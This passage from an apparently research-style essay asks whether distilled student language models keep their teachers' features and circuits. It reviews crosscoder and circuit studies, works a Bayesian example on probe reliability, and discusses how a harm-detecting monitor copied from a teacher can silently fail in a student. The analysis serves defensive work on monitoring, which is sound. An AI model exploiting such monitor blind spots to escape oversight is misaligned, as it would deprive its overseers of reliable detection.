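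The student may lack more of the teacher's features than the 0.1% obtained by dividing 42 by 32,768. Crosscoders tend to learn shared latents first, and the ones used here left about a quarter of the variation in the larger teachers' activations unexplained, which could include some of the teachers' own features. Yu and colleagues also examined only one middle layer of 28, so the results don't show whether features in earlier or later layers match.

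### New features after supervised fine-tuning

Developers often distil reasoning models more simply, by fine-tuning the student on text written by a stronger model. The student is trained on the words the teacher chose but not on the probabilities of the alternatives. Two groups have reported that this kind of training gives models new features.

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, compared Qwen models with versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1, at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Using crosscoders, they found that each pair shared most latents, but some latents belonged mainly to the distilled model. These included latents for self-correction, which were often active on the word "wait", and latents for checking a calculation. Amplifying one latent made the distilled model produce very long reasoning about "What is 5-1?", and amplifying another made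 its reasoning more concise.

When Baek and Tegmark removed groups of reasoning latents, the distilled model became much less likely to produce words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", while the base model barely changed. This is weak evidence that the latents are exclusive to the distilled model. Baek and Tegmark removed only latents whose decoder directions were longer in the distilled model than in the base model, so the removal was bound to take more out of the distilled model. Their crosscoder also penalised decoder length, which can make shared latents look exclusive to one model.

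The larger problem for estimating a prior is that they compared each student with its starting point, not with its teacher. A self-correction latent new to the student could be a counterpart to one in DeepSeek-R1, or it could be the student's own way of imitating how DeepSeek-R1 writes. Distinguishing these possibilities would require a comparison that includes the teacher.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two versions of the same base model on the same data, one with supervised fine-tuning on complete solutions and one with reinforcement learning. Most latents were shared by the base model and both trained versions. Supervised fine-tuning also produced many latents found almost only in the tuned model, and left others found almost only in the base model. Reinforcement learning produced far fewer of both kinds. The pattern held for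 two Qwen models and a Llama model.

If fine-tuning discards features, a student could lose a concept that its base model shared with the teacher. Test scores are consistent with such a loss. After supervised fine-tuning on reasoning data, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 40% to 69% on a set of mathematics problems but fell from 78% to 30% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. When trained with reinforcement learning instead, it still scored 76% on CommonsenseQA. The drop doesn't prove that the model lost the underlying features, since it may have stopped using them or begun to answer in a different format.

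Yu and colleagues found no new latents when they fine-tuned their Qwen3 student on its teacher's solutions. They suggest that their result differs from Shi and colleagues' because of the data, since their student imitated the same teacher, on the same questions, that it would later learn from. But the groups also used different methods. Shi and colleagues penalised decoder length, as Baek and Tegmark did, while Yu and colleagues used a BatchTopK crosscoder, which largely avoids false exclusives. Shi and colleagues also updated all the model's weights, whereas Yu and colleagues trained a small set of added weights on only 704 examples. Running a BatchTopK crosscoder on Shi and colleagues' models would show how many of the new latents are real.

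### Circuits in students with fewer layers

Crosscoders compare features at one layer. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared the steps that teachers and students take, mainly in GPT-2 and the half-depth DistilGPT-2. Their main task was to continue a series of numbers scattered among other words, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". They disabled one component at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the right number over the last number in the series weakened. These are the attention heads, which move information between tokens, that mattered most:

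| Role | GPT-2 | Change when disabled | DistilGPT-2 | Change when disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the numbers | Layer 4, head 4 | −33% | Layer 2, head 4 | −88% |
| Moves them to the last token | Layer 7, head 11 | −42% | Layer 3, head 11 | −73% |
| Helps find the next number | Layer 9, head 1 | −35% | Layer 4, head 1 | −78% |
| Detects repeated items | Layer 1, head 5 | −28% | No counterpart | |

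The student kept three of the four roles and depended much more on each one than the teacher did. Haskins and Adams attribute this greater dependence to the student having fewer spare components that can take over. Disabling a component also did more damage, on average, to the student than to the teacher in two other pairs, BERT with DistilBERT and Llama-3.1-8B with the 4-billion-parameter Minitron.

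DistilGPT-2 may have started as a copy of some of GPT-2's layers, including layers 4, 7 and 9, which would explain why the circuits match so well. In each of the three matched pairs in the table, the head has the same number in both models. Each layer has 12 heads, and a head's number doesn't affect what it can learn, so this would happen only about once in 1,728 cases if DistilGPT-2 had started from random weights.

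Copying would also explain some of what the student lacks. DistilGPT-2 has no counterpart to the layer 1 head that detects repeated items, or to a layer 8 MLP block that pushes GPT-2 towards the wrong answer, and the copy may have left those layers out. One of the student's MLP blocks resembles two of the teacher's, in layers 9 and 10, so the student also seems to have merged some of the teacher's computation. Minitron is a clearer case of inheritance, since its developers removed layers from Llama and then trained what was left to match the original. These pairs show that circuits can survive distillation when the student inherits them, but they are poor evidence that a student would rebuild its teacher's circuits from outputs alone.

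A component can also survive distillation even if the behaviour it supports is lost. Another task required the models to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. GPT-2 did this reliably, while DistilGPT-2 slightly preferred the wrong name on average. Haskins and Adams still found loose counterparts in the student for several of the teacher's heads, including one that copies names.

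Their overall alignment score does not reflect this failure. For each component of the teacher, it multiplies its similarity to the closest component in the student by how well the two agree in importance, and averages the results. GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 scored 0.92 on the names task, which the student can't do, and 0.95 on the numbers task. GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which is not its student, scored 0.77 on the numbers task. Two components that hardly matter count as agreeing in importance, which probably keeps all the scores high, and a score of 0.92 does not mean that the student has 92% of the teacher's circuit.

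*What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* (Wu, Lubana et al., 2024) studies transfer without comparing components. It defines a mechanism as a property of the data that one can change while holding the rest fixed, such as the background behind an object. A student shares the teacher's mechanisms if the same changes leave both models' outputs unchanged. Haskins and Adams report that, in this work, ordinary distillation often led students to rely on misleading cues instead of reproducing the teacher's reasoning. Students did better when they also learned to match how the teacher's outputs respond to small changes in the input, though transfer was still imperfect.

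This evidence is about behaviour, but it also bears on features. If a student responds to a change that its teacher ignores, the two can't be making the decision in the same way. Agreement on ordinary inputs is weaker evidence, since two competent networks will agree on easy cases whether or not one learned from the other. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) therefore proposes comparing teacher–student agreement with control conditions, and separating the inputs the teacher gets right from those it gets wrong.

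### An illustrative calculation

None of these studies used a noise ceiling and a null baseline to measure what share of a teacher's features have a counterpart in its student, so any specific prior is a judgement. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much the choice of prior matters.

Suppose a researcher gives a common feature, such as one for the names of countries, a 95% chance of having a counterpart in the student. She gives a rare feature, such as one for a particular kind of harmful request, a 40% chance. She then tests for each with a probe, a simple readout fitted to the student's activations. If the student has the feature, the probe detects it 90% of the time. If the student lacks it, the probe still reports it 20% of the time, perhaps because it has picked up a related property. With a prior of p, Bayes' rule gives

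P(shared, if the probe detects it) = 0.9p / [0.9p + 0.2(1 − p)]

P(shared, if it does not) = 0.1p / [0.1p + 0.8(1 − p)].

| Feature | Prior | If the probe detects it | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 95% | 99% | 70% |
| Rare | 40% | 75% | 8% |

The probe adds little for the common feature. If it doesn't detect the feature, the student probably has it anyway and the probe missed it. For the rare feature, the probe's result matters far more than the prior, but a positive result still leaves a one-in-four chance that the student lacks it.

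The false-alarm rate may be the most optimistic assumption in the example. If the researcher wants to know whether the student uses the feature, and not just whether a readout can recover it, false alarms could easily reach 50%. A positive result would then raise the probability of the rare feature only from 40% to 55%. A second test would help if it made different mistakes: with the original error rates, two independent positive results would raise the probability to 93%. Another readout on the same activations would probably repeat the first one's errors, so a better second test would be to push the student's activations along the feature's direction and see whether its answers change.

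A high prior for each feature also doesn't imply a high prior for a whole set. Suppose a monitoring system relies on 20 features, each with a 95% chance of having a counterpart in the student. If these chances are independent, the probability that all 20 have counterparts is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

The 20 features are probably not preserved independently, because the same base model, data and loss of width affect them all. Suppose that 90% of distillations go well and preserve each feature with 99% probability, while the other 10% go badly and preserve each with only 59%. Each feature still has a 95% chance overall, but the chance of having all 20 is now 74%. Most failures occur in the bad distillations, which lose about eight of the 20 features on average.

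Features could also compete for space in a narrow student. In the extreme case, the student always has room for exactly 19 of the 20 features, and each is equally likely to be the one it drops. Each feature then has a 95% chance of being kept, but the student never has all 20. If a researcher knows only that each feature has a 95% chance, the chance that the student has the full set could be anywhere from 0% to 95%.

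If most of the variation comes from whether a distillation is good or bad, checking a few features reveals a lot about the others. In the example with good and bad distillations, if an error-free test finds the first five features, the chance that the student has all of the other 15 features rises to 85%. If the features were independent, it would stay at 46%.

### When a researcher might rely on the prior

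The prior is strongest when the student starts from the teacher's own base model and trains lightly on varied data, and when the base model already uses the feature often. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that such a feature will usually remain after distillation. The prior is weakest for a rare concept that the teacher learned late in training, when the student is narrower than the teacher, starts from a different base model and trains on narrow data. Most real cases fall between these two, and the prior also depends on which kind of sameness the researcher needs.

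A researcher who only needs the student to behave like the teacher can expect good agreement on inputs like those in the distillation data, because distillation trains for that directly. She hardly needs evidence from independent networks, because she can compare the two models' outputs. She should be less confident about unusual inputs, where Wu and colleagues found that students can follow different cues than the teacher does.

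The student's outputs also give good reason to think it holds the same information as the teacher. If its answers change correctly whenever a request becomes harmful, its activations must carry some information about harm. But a simple readout may not find that information in a particular layer. This reasoning also fails for properties that the teacher encodes but neither model's outputs reveal.

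Evidence from independent networks is probably most useful for predicting which inputs a student will represent as similar. Language models of the same family largely place the same texts close together, and a student usually has even more in common with its teacher. A developer replacing the teacher with the student in a document similarity search could therefore reasonably start with a high prior that the two place the same texts close together. This evidence is of little use for monitoring refusals, because they involve only a few of a model's inputs.

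For an individual feature, the best argument for relying on the prior is that models with a common origin seem to share most features, while the tools for checking are unreliable. When a probe has high error rates, it may be reasonable to trust a 95% prior over one search that doesn't find the feature. The argument against is that a monitor is most valuable for the features with the lowest priors. If the student lacks the feature, a monitor copied from the teacher without checking may flag nothing, which would look the same as an absence of harmful requests.

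The prior for a shared circuit should be lower still, unless the student inherited the relevant layers. A student with half as many layers can't reproduce every step of its teacher's computation in the same order. Even where Haskins and Adams found the same roles in both models, the student depended on them to a very different degree. An intervention that is safe in the teacher could therefore do much more damage in the student.

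A prior also gives only the probability that the student has a counterpart. To monitor that counterpart, a researcher needs its direction in the student's activation space. Finding the direction already requires running the student on some inputs and fitting a map or a probe, and testing the result on harmful and harmless requests takes little extra work.
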